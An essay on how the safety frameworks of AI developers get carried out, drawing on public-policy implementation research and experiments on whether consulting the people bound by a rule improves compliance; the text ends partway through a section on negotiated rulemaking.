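# Stakeholder support and the implementation of AI safety frameworks

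## What AI safety frameworks are and who has to carry them out

An AI safety framework is a company's policy for handling severe risks from the advanced AI models it develops. It states which risks the company tests for, what results will make it act, and what protections it will then apply. Examples of these risks are a chatbot that could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon, or a system that could break into well-defended computer networks on its own. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and at least nine other companies have published frameworks since 2023, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers in California and officials in the European Union have since drawn on them.

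A handful of specialists developed the idea of AI safety frameworks, but carrying them out takes far more people, many of whom work for other firms or for governments and had no part in the drafting. It is an open question how much it matters whether anyone consulted these people first and whether they support the result.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks are based on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards, or to delay, if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that requires stronger safeguards, and a safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk.

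Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has such a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards for models at that level. Classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, block dangerous exchanges, though trusted users can get exemptions. Testers try to get past the classifiers, and outsiders who find a way can earn a reward. Anthropic also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the classifiers.

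The company first sketches a threat model, a plausible route from the AI model to the harm, and identifies the steps an attacker could not manage alone. Evaluation staff then test the model on those steps. They have to elicit the best performance they can, since a less thorough test would understate the danger. If the model reaches the capability threshold, the company applies safeguards, and someone has to judge whether they are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as two thresholds in sequence, one for what the model can do and one for whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or train it further.

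The wording of a threshold matters because it sets the baseline for measuring risk. OpenAI's counterpart for biological and chemical weapons compares the help a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline like this is clear, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that it can hold back a developer whose rivals take fewer precautions. A threshold can instead measure the risk a model adds to what is already on the market. Each new model may then add only a little risk, while the total rises without any company crossing its threshold.

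Test results are also often ambiguous, and in the best-known cases companies acted without a clear result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help someone build a biological weapon. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out after preliminary tests that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Of OpenAI's two levels, "high" requires adequate safeguards before release, and "critical" requires them during development as well (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

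Not every framework has all these parts. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and looked for nine elements.

| Element | What the company commits to | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Naming the abilities that call for new safeguards | 9 |
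| Model weight security | Protecting the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limiting what users can get the model to do | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Holding back a release if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stopping further development if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing in ways that do not understate the model's ability | 7 |
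| Timing of evaluations | Testing at stated points or intervals | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight from inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Updating the policy | Revising the framework by a stated process | 12 |

The count includes any framework with a passage on the subject, and the passages differ greatly in strength. Even so, a third of the companies had no conditions for halting development.

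### How the idea spread

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed and promoted the idea in 2023 with ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR. The founding text is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. METR wanted each developer to decide which AI abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections would contain the danger, how to catch early warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could verify that it kept its commitments.

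METR gave the example of a model that could help with biological weapons. The developer would have to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and that no malicious actor could steal the weights. If it could not keep users from getting the help, it could not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

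Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its framework in 2024. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that Britain encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted that November.

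Safety frameworks spread much more widely through the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Meta, Zhipu AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each signatory without a framework promised to publish one before the following summit, in France in early 2025. All sixteen companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

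Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them as having published a framework by December 2025 and six as not having done so. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on devices. Trackers disagree about Zhipu AI. METR put it among the six, while the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a table from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed its framework as published a month earlier. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025. The increase is consistent with a deadline in February of that year, though some of those companies might have published anyway.

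In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, signatories agree to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They also agree to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing their frameworks, so a company could meet this commitment by explaining that it had involved none of them.

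### What the drafters wanted

One of the drafters' three goals was to press companies into action. A developer that has declared a model unsafe without certain protections has a strong reason to build them, and METR stressed that a framework commits a company to succeed in building them if it wants to keep developing more capable models. This pressure can work even if the company is able to break its promise, as long as its managers care about the embarrassment that could follow.

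Another goal was to test practices that law could later require. Rules that depend on testing need a lot of detail on which tests to run, how often, and which protections should follow. METR thought companies could experiment with these details faster than a legislature could, and that the people who had done the work would be valuable to regulators. It expected voluntary commitments alone to be insufficient. When readers worried in October 2023 that the post offered frameworks as a substitute for regulation, METR reworded it to rule out that interpretation.

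The drafters also hoped to build agreement about risk. METR pitched the idea both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it far too early to worry. Both camps could accept a rule that development stops if tests reveal a dangerous ability and otherwise continues, though METR added the condition that the tests be accurate enough. The "cannot rule it out" cases show why this condition matters, because two people who disagree about AI risk can read an inconclusive test in opposite ways. A voluntary industry-wide pause was not a core goal, although many early critics assumed it was.

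These goals depend on different people. The first needs engineers and managers at one company to do unglamorous work on time. The second needs legislators who want the results, and it helps if several companies have tried the same practice. Agreement about risk has to include people who never shared the drafters' worries.

### Five things that get confused

Publishing a framework, implementing it, complying with it, reducing risk through it, and having support for it are separate things, and none guarantees the next. Implementation means turning a written policy into what people and systems do. Compliance is narrower and means doing exactly what the text requires.

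Take an imaginary developer that promises to filter requests about biological weapons and to test the filter before every release.

- It publishes the promise and assigns no engineers to it. The framework exists and nothing has changed, which is symbolic adoption. Organisation researchers call it decoupling.
- Engineers build the filter and it works well, but the company ships an update before the test has finished. It has implemented the policy and broken it.
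- The company then tests before every release, as promised, with questions in English only. Attackers write in other languages. The company complies, and the risk has hardly moved.
- After it mends that gap, the risk falls. Meanwhile drug researchers complain about false alarms, the sales team wants exemptions, and no legislator has heard of the filter. The safeguard works, and few people would defend it in the next budget round.

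A company can also pledge support without publishing a framework. The French developer Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by METR's December 2025 count, and it came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

Real cases are harder to classify than hypothetical ones, and a company's own word is weak evidence that it has implemented its framework. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute put both Anthropic and xAI in its top class, "published & substantially implemented", based on their own survey answers. Its summer 2026 index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and xAI a failing one. The two ratings do not strictly contradict each other, because the index covers much more than frameworks and xAI's practice may have slipped in between.

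*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the effect of current safeguards and frameworks on potential harms remains uncertain. California legislators seem to have recognized some of these gaps, since Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

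Buy-in, political support and consultation also need to be distinguished. Buy-in is an implementer's willingness to spend effort on a policy, beyond agreeing with its aim. An engineer may think a weapons filter is a good idea and still put it off because of a product launch. Political support is backing from those who can pass, fund, delay or repeal a policy. Consultation is asking affected parties for their views before a policy is settled, whether or not they can change it. A company can therefore consult widely without gaining buy-in or political support.

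### Who has to act

An implementer is anyone who must act for the policy to be carried out. For the weapons filter, this includes the company's own evaluation staff, engineers, product teams and executives. It also includes cloud partners and auditors, with whom the company can bargain, and rivals, legislators and regulators, over whom it has no authority.

- Evaluation staff design the tests, draw out the model's full ability, and report in time for the result to affect a release. They also have to say so when a result is unclear.
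- Engineers build the filter into the systems that customers use and keep it working as those systems change. Security engineers protect the weights. The text they work from changes too: Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.
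- Product teams live with the cost. A filter can slow a service down and turn away legitimate biologists, and product staff have to handle the complaints without quietly weakening it. Someone among them also has to judge who deserves an exemption.
- Executives assign people and money, which the Seoul signatories promised to do in so many words. They decide what to do about ambiguous results, and they are the ones who must hold back a profitable model if the safeguards are not ready.
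- Cloud partners sell access to the same model on their own platforms. They need to run equivalent filters, or an attacker can simply go to them.
- Rival companies need comparable safeguards on comparable models. If one developer refuses to help with a weapon and another does not, the refusal protects the first company's reputation more than it protects the public.
- Auditors and outside testers check the company's claims, for which they need access to models and internal documents, and enough independence to report bad news. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deploying it.
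- Legislators choose which voluntary practices become duties, vote the money for enforcement, and decide later whether to keep the law. Their choices feed back into the companies' paperwork. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.
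- Regulators turn the statute into routine supervision. They have to hire people who can tell a searching test from a feeble one, obtain the evidence, and act when a company falls short, often against a firm that knows far more about its model than they do.

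## Counting the steps between a written framework and a working safeguard

A weapons filter can arrive late or never, even when everyone whose work it depends on thinks it is a good idea. Political scientists have studied failures of this kind since the early 1970s, mostly in government programmes. Several have proposed ways to judge, before anyone adopts a policy, whether people will manage to carry it out.

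### A jobs programme in Oakland

A federal programme in Oakland, California, drew wide attention to the problem. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984), first published in 1973, traced what happened to it. In 1965 Congress had created a fund for public works that would help the long-term unemployed. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency, had $23 million of it for Oakland and a target of 3,000 jobs. The Port of Oakland was to build an aircraft maintenance hangar and lease it to World Airways, which in return would hire local people who had been out of work for a long time, most of them from racial minorities.

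*The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) summarizes a case in which money was available, local actors seemed well disposed and conflict appeared minimal, yet almost nothing had happened after several years. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the delay on causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", chiefly the number of approvals that people had to obtain and then keep.

Many of the future mechanics needed training, for example, and the plan for it needed approval from World Airways, the EDA, California's employment department and units of two federal departments. They negotiated for nearly two years, until one of the federal departments vetoed the plan in 1968. Meanwhile, the Port had discovered that the hangar would cost almost $5 million more than expected and asked the EDA to pay. The EDA tried to use the request to get firmer hiring promises from the airline, then refused it in early 1969. Architects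 did not get contracts for the hangar's plans until mid-1971. By then the programme had produced perhaps 100 jobs, and few if any went to the long-term unemployed.

The parties had also agreed on less than it seemed. World Airways welcomed new jobs, but it rejected any contract that would let the EDA reclaim money if the airline hired too few people. It accepted only a clause requiring a hiring plan, and in 1969 it replaced its plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities. The delays are only part of the explanation, because the airline agreed with the aim but had little buy-in.

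### The arithmetic of agreement

Pressman and Wildavsky illustrated the problem with a calculation. Suppose a programme needs n agreements, each of which succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that two agreements both succeed is p × p. Each further agreement multiplies the result by p again, so the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ.

They counted about seventy agreements for Oakland. If each has a 95% chance of success, the whole programme has a 0.95⁷⁰ chance, or about 3%. At 99% each, the programme's chance is still only 49%. For a 90% chance overall, each agreement would need about a 99.85% chance. Even with only fourteen agreements at 95% each, the programme is more likely to fail than succeed.

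Many large programmes succeed, which is hard to explain on these numbers. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, kept the probability theory but dropped some of the assumptions. People whose request fails can ask again. They can also package several approvals into one decision, start with those whose consent will sway others, or cut the policy down so that it needs fewer approvals. These tactics greatly improve the odds of success.

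A small example with invented probabilities shows the effect. The imaginary developer from the previous section wants a working weapons filter, which takes six tasks. Staff must decide which requests are dangerous, train the classifier, build it into every product, test it against skilled attackers, set up exemptions for legitimate biologists, and persuade the cloud partners to run an equivalent filter. Each task succeeds with probability 0.9.

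| How the developer organises the work | Chance that it completes everything planned |
|---|---|
| One try at each task | 0.53 |
| Two independent tries at each task | 0.94 |
| One spare try for the whole project, for whichever task fails first | 0.85 |
| Six tasks packaged into three decisions, each at 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Two of the six tasks dropped | 0.66 |

Both tries at a task fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so each task succeeds with probability 0.99, and all six succeed with probability 0.99⁶, or 0.94. Allowing a second try is the improvement that requires the least extra work. A schedule with time to repeat each task once provides most of the benefit, but if the launch date leaves no time for repeats, the probability falls back to 0.53.

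Combining decisions and dropping tasks are both riskier than the table suggests. Someone who dislikes one part of a package can hold up the rest, so the combined decision may well have less than a 0.9 chance of success. If the developer drops the cloud partners from the plan, it is more likely to finish the filter, but attackers can bypass it.

### What independence hides

A second try is independent of the first only if it can fail for a different reason. A cloud partner that refuses an equivalent filter because of its cost will probably refuse again next month. If a second try at a failed task works only 30% of the time, each task succeeds with probability 0.93 and the whole project with probability 0.65.

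Tasks can also share a cause of failure. In a hypothetical group of six similar companies, executives at five back the filter, and each task there has a 0.98 chance of success. Executives at the sixth do not, and the chance is 0.5. The average is still 0.9, but a company picked at random now has a 0.74 chance of finishing at the first attempt, because the failures are concentrated in the sixth company. Allowing a second try at each task raises this to only 0.86, and the sixth company's own chance of finishing is then 0.18. If executive backing matters as much as these invented numbers assume, repeated tries by staff lower down can't make up for its absence.

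The average can also hide a weak task. Five tasks with a 0.97 chance of success and one with a 0.6 chance give the project about the same odds as six tasks at 0.9, roughly one half. If the weak task is the negotiation with the cloud partners, more engineers will hardly help, but raising that task to 0.9 lifts the project's chance of success to 0.77.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the original model and concluded that its "proof" depends on its assumptions and that the probability estimates have no empirical basis. The number of steps is also partly the analyst's choice. An analyst who splits each of the developer's six tasks in two and keeps the probability of each at 0.9 gets 0.28 for the same filter.

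The calculation is therefore a poor forecast, but it can still help in comparing two designs of the same policy. A study of California's coastal commissions, which regulated building along the shore, supports the idea that the number of consents matters. The commissions did well at protecting scenic views, for which they had all the legal authority they needed. They did worse at opening beaches to the public, which required the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies. In the filter example, a developer could likewise mark which tasks its own staff can finish and which need someone else's consent.

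### Conditions for control from the top

Montjoy and O'Toole, in *Toward a Theory of Policy Implementation*, thought that the nature of a policy might make some problems predictable, but noted that there was no theory to predict them. Researchers have since proposed several rival methods for doing so. These are easiest to compare on a single commitment, modelled on Anthropic's: once a model reaches the threshold for biological weapons, the developer will block requests for help with such weapons but exempt trusted researchers.

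The political scientists Daniel Mazmanian and Paul Sabatier started from the official decision, usually a statute, and asked what would make others carry it out. They accepted that no legislature can dictate every action of the people below it, but thought it could keep those actions within acceptable bounds if six conditions held. Sabatier set out these conditions and reviewed them against more than twenty cases in *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research* (1986).

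| Condition | What it would mean for the filter |
|---|---|
| Clear and consistent objectives | The text settles how many legitimate biologists the filter may turn away |
| Adequate causal theory | Blocking this model's answers really does deprive attackers of help |
| A structure that encourages compliance | Few people can stall the work, and no model ships before the filter passes its test |
| Committed and skilful implementers | Engineers know how to build the filter and have the time |
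| Support from interest groups and those in authority | Executives keep paying for the filter and customers put up with it |
| No outside change that undermines the support or the causal theory | No rival offers an equally capable model without a filter |

Policy drafters can address objectives, causal theory and structure in the text, but commitment, support and outside conditions depend mostly on what happens afterwards. Of these conditions, the filter's causal theory looks like the weak point. The EDA paid for a building and hoped that jobs would follow, and a developer that filters its own model hopes that attackers have nowhere else to go. If attackers do have an alternative, good engineering can't repair the policy.

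Sabatier admitted that he was assessing his own work, though other researchers had chosen most of the cases. He found that support from the implementing agency was probably the condition that mattered most consistently. In six cases, the founders had created a new institution to run the programme, and in many others they had picked a sympathetic existing one. Where they could do neither, as with extra teaching for disadvantaged American pupils, implementation suffered. A developer can follow the founders' approach by giving responsibility for the filter to a team with no sales target. Sabatier also saw some evidence that interest groups matter more in the United States than in many European countries, presumably because European agencies are more independent.

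He changed his mind about clear objectives, writing that the emphasis on them "was a mistake" because very few programmes have clear and consistent objectives at the start or even ten years later. He proposed asking whether a programme does acceptably on each of several conflicting goals. Norway's regional colleges, for example, had to serve local students and also fit into a national system. After a decade they were satisfactory by every measure, though excellent by few. The filter has a similar pair of goals, and it could fail by missing attackers or by driving biologists away.

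He also warns in the review that reforms can be too modest or too sweeping. Among several European university reforms, a very modest Swedish change to admissions attracted too little commitment, and a German plan to remake the whole system met too much resistance. Britain's Open University, which was ambitious but left other universities largely alone, did best. These few cases are weak evidence about AI companies, but if the pattern holds there, a weapons filter should be easier to carry out than a promise to halt all development, because the filter inspires some people and threatens few.

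Most early studies covered about four to six years. Some programmes that looked like failures over that period, including the American teaching scheme, looked better after ten years because their supporters had learned from the early evaluations and strengthened the rules. The oldest AI safety framework turned three in September 2026, so it is too early to conclude from their first results that frameworks have failed.

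### Starting from the person who acts

Critics thought Mazmanian and Sabatier were wrong to start with the statute, because a researcher who does so tends to treat its authors as the main actors and everyone else as an obstacle. Richard Elmore, a scholar of education policy, argued that policymakers have little direct control over implementation and called the belief that they control it a "noble lie". Evidence from American schools offers some support for his argument. *The noble lie of evidence based turnaround strategies*, from the Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research group, reviewed state takeovers of struggling schools and districts. States had brought about improvement in some cases, but the results were inconsistent even where they used similar approaches.

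In 1979, Elmore published an alternative called backward mapping. The planner first describes what the person at the end of the chain should do differently, then asks what that person would need in order to do it. The planner repeats the question at each level above and writes the policy text last.

For the filter commitment, the person at the end might be a reviewer who decides whether a blocked account really belongs to a vaccine laboratory. She needs to know who the customer is, so the product team has to collect proof of identity at sign-up. She sometimes needs a biologist's opinion, so a manager has to hire one or find one on call. She also needs to be able to refuse a large customer without the sales team overruling her, which only an executive can guarantee. A drafter who starts from the threshold could easily write only "exemptions for trusted researchers", while one who works backwards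 like this would put the reviewer's authority into the framework.

Michael Lipsky, another political scientist, explained why the reviewer's working conditions matter so much. He studied what he called street-level bureaucrats, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They have more cases than they can handle properly and considerable discretion, so they develop shortcuts, and the public experiences these shortcuts as the policy. A reviewer with two hundred accounts in her queue may start to approve every university email address. She might still defend the framework if asked, but her shortcut would also approve an attacker with a student account.

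Software moves this discretion to other people. A typical classifier scores everybody's requests by the same rule, but an engineer chooses the score above which it blocks a request. A lower cut-off stops more attackers but also turns away more biologists. This choice may affect what the filter achieves more than anything in the published framework does, and an engineer could change it in an afternoon after a week of complaints.

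Researchers who start from the bottom can also find that the official policy was not the main cause of what happened. Sabatier cites a study of the Netherlands, which concluded that energy policy and fuel prices affected firms' pollution control more than the government's pollution programmes did. Similarly, a developer might build an effective weapons filter because its corporate customers insist on one or its lawyers fear a lawsuit, with little influence from its safety framework.

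The approach has its own blind spot, because it doesn't account for how the people at the bottom came to be there. Someone who interviewed California's coastal officials would have learned that most of them cared about the environment, but might not have learned that the coastal law made such officials likely by dividing appointments between state and local governments. Interviews with a developer's reviewers could similarly fail to reveal that an executive had chosen careful people and protected them.

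Sabatier advised starting from the top where one programme dominates a field, and from the bottom where many organisations share the work and none is in charge. The filter falls between these cases. The company has a clear chain of command, so the six conditions are a reasonable checklist for what its executives should provide. Once cloud partners and rival developers are involved, nobody is in charge, and it makes more sense to ask what each would need in order to act.

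### Vague wording and delayed disputes

In a 1995 review of the field, Matland argued that the right approach depends on the policy. He sorted policies by ambiguity (how unclear the goals or methods are) and conflict (how far the parties' interests clash). This gives four types of implementation, and different parts of the filter commitment belong to different types.

| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mostly decides the outcome | Part of the filter commitment |
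|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | Blocking an open request for help with a weapon |
| Political | Low | High | Power | Holding back a finished model because its filter failed the test |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local circumstances and who takes part | Finding out how to test a filter against skilled attackers |
| Symbolic | High | High | The strength of local coalitions | Deciding whether an unclear test result means the model has reached the threshold |

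Matland's "symbolic implementation" differs from symbolic adoption. It may change a great deal, but the result depends on who is strongest in each place.

The parts listed in the table seem to need different remedies. More staff would help with the open requests but would do little for the decision to hold back a finished model, which requires someone with the power to refuse a launch. Cooperation between companies could help with the testing methods, since the companies all lack the same knowledge. The unclear test result is the hardest to remedy, because the parties disagree about what to do and the text does not settle it.

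Drafters often create this last situation on purpose, or at least accept it, because vague wording makes agreement easier. An evaluation lead who wants a strict filter and a product lead who wants a quick launch can both sign a promise of "adequate safeguards" while picturing different filters. The sixteen companies at the Seoul summit could each choose their own risk thresholds, and probably not all of them would have signed a text that specified the thresholds.

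The disagreement returns when someone has to act. *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, 2016), a study of Greek higher education, describes how ambiguity leaves a law open to interpretation by those who put it into practice. For the filter, those people are a few participants in a meeting shortly before a launch, with a product waiting and a rival perhaps ahead. The outside experts who helped draft the text are probably not in the room. Something similar happened in Oakland, where the EDA settled for a hiring plan because World Airways would not accept an enforceable promise. The EDA then spent years trying to recover what it had given up in the contract.

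Some vagueness in a framework reflects real uncertainty. In 2023 nobody knew which tests would best reveal a dangerous ability, and a framework that specified them in detail might have tied companies to bad ones. Leaving the wording open makes sense while people are still learning, as long as they are trying to answer the same question. Vague wording becomes a problem when it hides a conflict of interest, because more research will not resolve that conflict.

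Drafters can check which kind they have by testing the text on invented cases before adopting it. Suppose a vaccine company pays the developer well, wants an exemption from the filter, and refuses to name the scientists who will use the model. The drafters could separately ask the heads of evaluation and sales whether this customer counts as a "trusted researcher". If the two give the same answer, the phrase is probably clear enough. If they disagree, the drafters can settle the question then, or at least write down who will decide it.

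## Whether consulting the people bound by a rule makes them follow it

A developer that asks its heads of evaluation and sales how they understand one phrase is already consulting them on a small scale. It could go much further and invite engineers, product teams, cloud partners, biologists and outside critics to comment on the whole framework before it takes effect. It could also leave the drafting to a few specialists and explain the result afterwards, which is closer to how the first frameworks were written.

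### What a small group does well, and what it misses

The most obvious advantage of a small drafting group is speed. Anthropic revises its policy so often that it could hardly consult widely on every version. A small group can also consist entirely of experts. Few people understand both how someone might make a biological weapon and how to test whether an AI model could help them do it, and a larger group might spend much of its time teaching the others.

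A draft that lists the steps a model can help with, or the tricks that got past the filter, is also dangerous to share because it would help an attacker. And every additional party can ask for something in return for its consent, as World Airways did in Oakland, and these concessions may weaken a strict draft.

A small group writing a rule is less likely to know how much work the rule creates for other people, and it can't assume that they will make an effort to follow a rule they didn't help write. Consultation might help in three ways, which are easy to confuse because they all lead to better compliance.

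| Mechanism | How it would work for the weapons filter | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Practical information | Product staff point out that the filter's test takes longer than the gap between releases, and the drafters change the schedule | Everyone follows the revised rule better, including people who had no chance to comment |
| Legitimacy | Staff come to see the drafters as competent and fair, and defer to them | People who had the chance to comment comply more than others under the same text, even if they suggested nothing |
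| Commitment | A product lead who backed the filter feels bound by her own choice | People who chose the rule comply more, and people who opposed it do not |

People also learn about a rule by being consulted on it, and that alone may improve compliance. A good test therefore needs a comparison group that learns about the rule but gets no chance to comment.

### Vietnamese factories and a draft safety rule

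In *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, Malesky and Taussig tested this in Vietnam. The labour ministry was drafting a regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. The researchers worked with the national chamber of commerce, which has close ties to the government, and randomly divided 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi into three groups.

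Interviewers visited every firm in late 2014 or early 2015. A control group of 388 firms watched a video about the chamber's work. Another 295 received the draft regulation, a list of its eleven most demanding clauses, and a video about those clauses. The interviewers gave the remaining 517 the same information and then asked for their views on each clause. About thirteen months later, safety auditors who did not know the study's design visited the firms, offered free advice, and judged how well each factory met the regulation.

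Of the 830 firms that took part in the second round, 38% refused to let the auditor onto the factory floor. Firms that had a chance to comment on the rule were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely than the others to let the auditor in. Firms that had only received information about the rule were no more willing than the control group, so hearing about the rule does not explain the difference.

The effect on safety itself is much less certain. Malesky and Taussig counted every factory that refused to let the auditor in as completely non-compliant, which gave average scores of 40% for the consulted firms, 35% for the informed firms and 36% for the control group. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that counting refusals this way accounts for nearly all of the difference. Dividing each score by the share of factories that let the auditor in gives about 60% in all three groups, so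 the factories that auditors saw were about equally compliant whether or not the firm had been able to comment.

Malesky and Taussig tested how much the consulted group's advantage depends on conditions at the firms that refused inspection. The advantage is statistically significant if those firms met no more than about 32% of the requirements on average, and it disappears at about 60%. Firms that refused probably did have worse conditions, since such firms had more to hide. If consultation persuaded some of them to accept inspection, the equal averages could conceal an improvement. But the best-supported result is greater openness to inspection, and the researchers had not registered even that in advance as a measure of compliance.

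The firms' opinions of the government also improved. The share agreeing that officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them rose from 50% to 73% among consulted firms and from 52% to 69% among the rest. Most of the increase therefore occurred even without consultation, perhaps because all the firms had seen a flattering picture of how the government makes rules.

The results fit legitimacy better than the other two mechanisms. Only 28% of the consulted firms made a comment clear and substantial enough to help the drafters, and the effects were no smaller when Malesky and Taussig left these firms out. Most of the others had neither chosen nor improved the rule. Consulted firms may have learned more about the rule, since 58% of them remembered hearing of the draft, compared with 45% of informed firms. To check this, the researchers sent some of the informed firms the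 same follow-up report that consulted firms received. The consulted firms still scored 6.8 percentage points higher on compliance, again with refusals counted as zero.

### Students who vote for a fine

Commitment is easier to isolate in a laboratory, where people can choose the rule themselves. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had 276 Brown University students play for money in groups of four. In each round, the computer paired the students and each chose whether to cooperate. Each earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that student earned 10 and the defector earned 60. Defecting therefore paid better whatever the partner did, and cooperation fell from 32% to 7% over ten rounds.

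The students then voted on what amounted to a fine, which cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. Even with this fine, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner is very likely to cooperate too. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 50p + 10(1 − p) points on average and defecting earns 48p + 40(1 − p). Cooperating therefore earns more only if p is greater than 30/32, or about 94%.

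In some groups, the majority vote decided whether there would be a fine. In others, a computer imposed or withheld the fine at random regardless of the votes, and the students were told this. Because people who vote for a fine may be more cooperative to begin with, Dal Bó and colleagues compared students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the vote had decided it.

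| Cooperation in the first round with the fine | The group's vote decided | The computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |

The vote made a large difference to supporters of the fine and none to its opponents, as expected under the commitment mechanism. The result for opponents is shaky, however, because only 17 of them were in groups that voted the fine in. Supporters may instead have responded to what the vote revealed about their group. A student who learns that the group wanted the fine has reason to expect the others to cooperate, which matters a great deal when the threshold is 94%. Dal Bó and colleagues examined this possibility and concluded that the information in the vote did not account for the effect.

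Other experiments have had mixed results. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) lists about two dozen in which people cooperated more under rules they had voted for, and eleven with mixed or no clear effects. In one experiment, voting made supporters of a penalty more cooperative and outvoted opponents less cooperative by about the same amount. When researchers repeated a Swiss experiment in China, people cooperated more under imposed rules than under rules they had chosen. In another study, the benefit was much greater in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, which suggests it may be small in a company with thousands of employees.

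A staff vote on a strict weapons filter might therefore strengthen the resolve of engineers who already want the filter. The vote might have no effect on the product lead whose launch the filter delays, or even harden her opposition, and her cooperation is the most in doubt.

### What AI practitioners ask for

Neither experiment could test whether comments improve a rule, because the final Vietnamese regulation was the same for every firm and the students had only one fine to vote on. For AI, the nearest evidence comes from asking practitioners what they need. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for making AI systems fairer.

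They found that a checklist could turn informal efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of individual employees who push for fairness. They also warned that people may misuse a checklist that does not reflect practitioners' needs, and that a company's culture can affect how well a checklist works. Specialists who know the risk but not the workplace could easily miss these points. But the study examined what practitioners wanted and did not measure whether the checklist made their products fairer.

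### Negotiating the text with the people it binds

In the most extensive form of consultation, the people bound by a rule negotiate its wording. Under the American procedure of negotiated rulemaking, a federal agency sets up a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The committee meets in public and tries to agree on a draft, which the agency then usually publishes for the usual public comment. Congress endorsed the procedure in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. Supporters promised quicker rules and fewer lawsuits.

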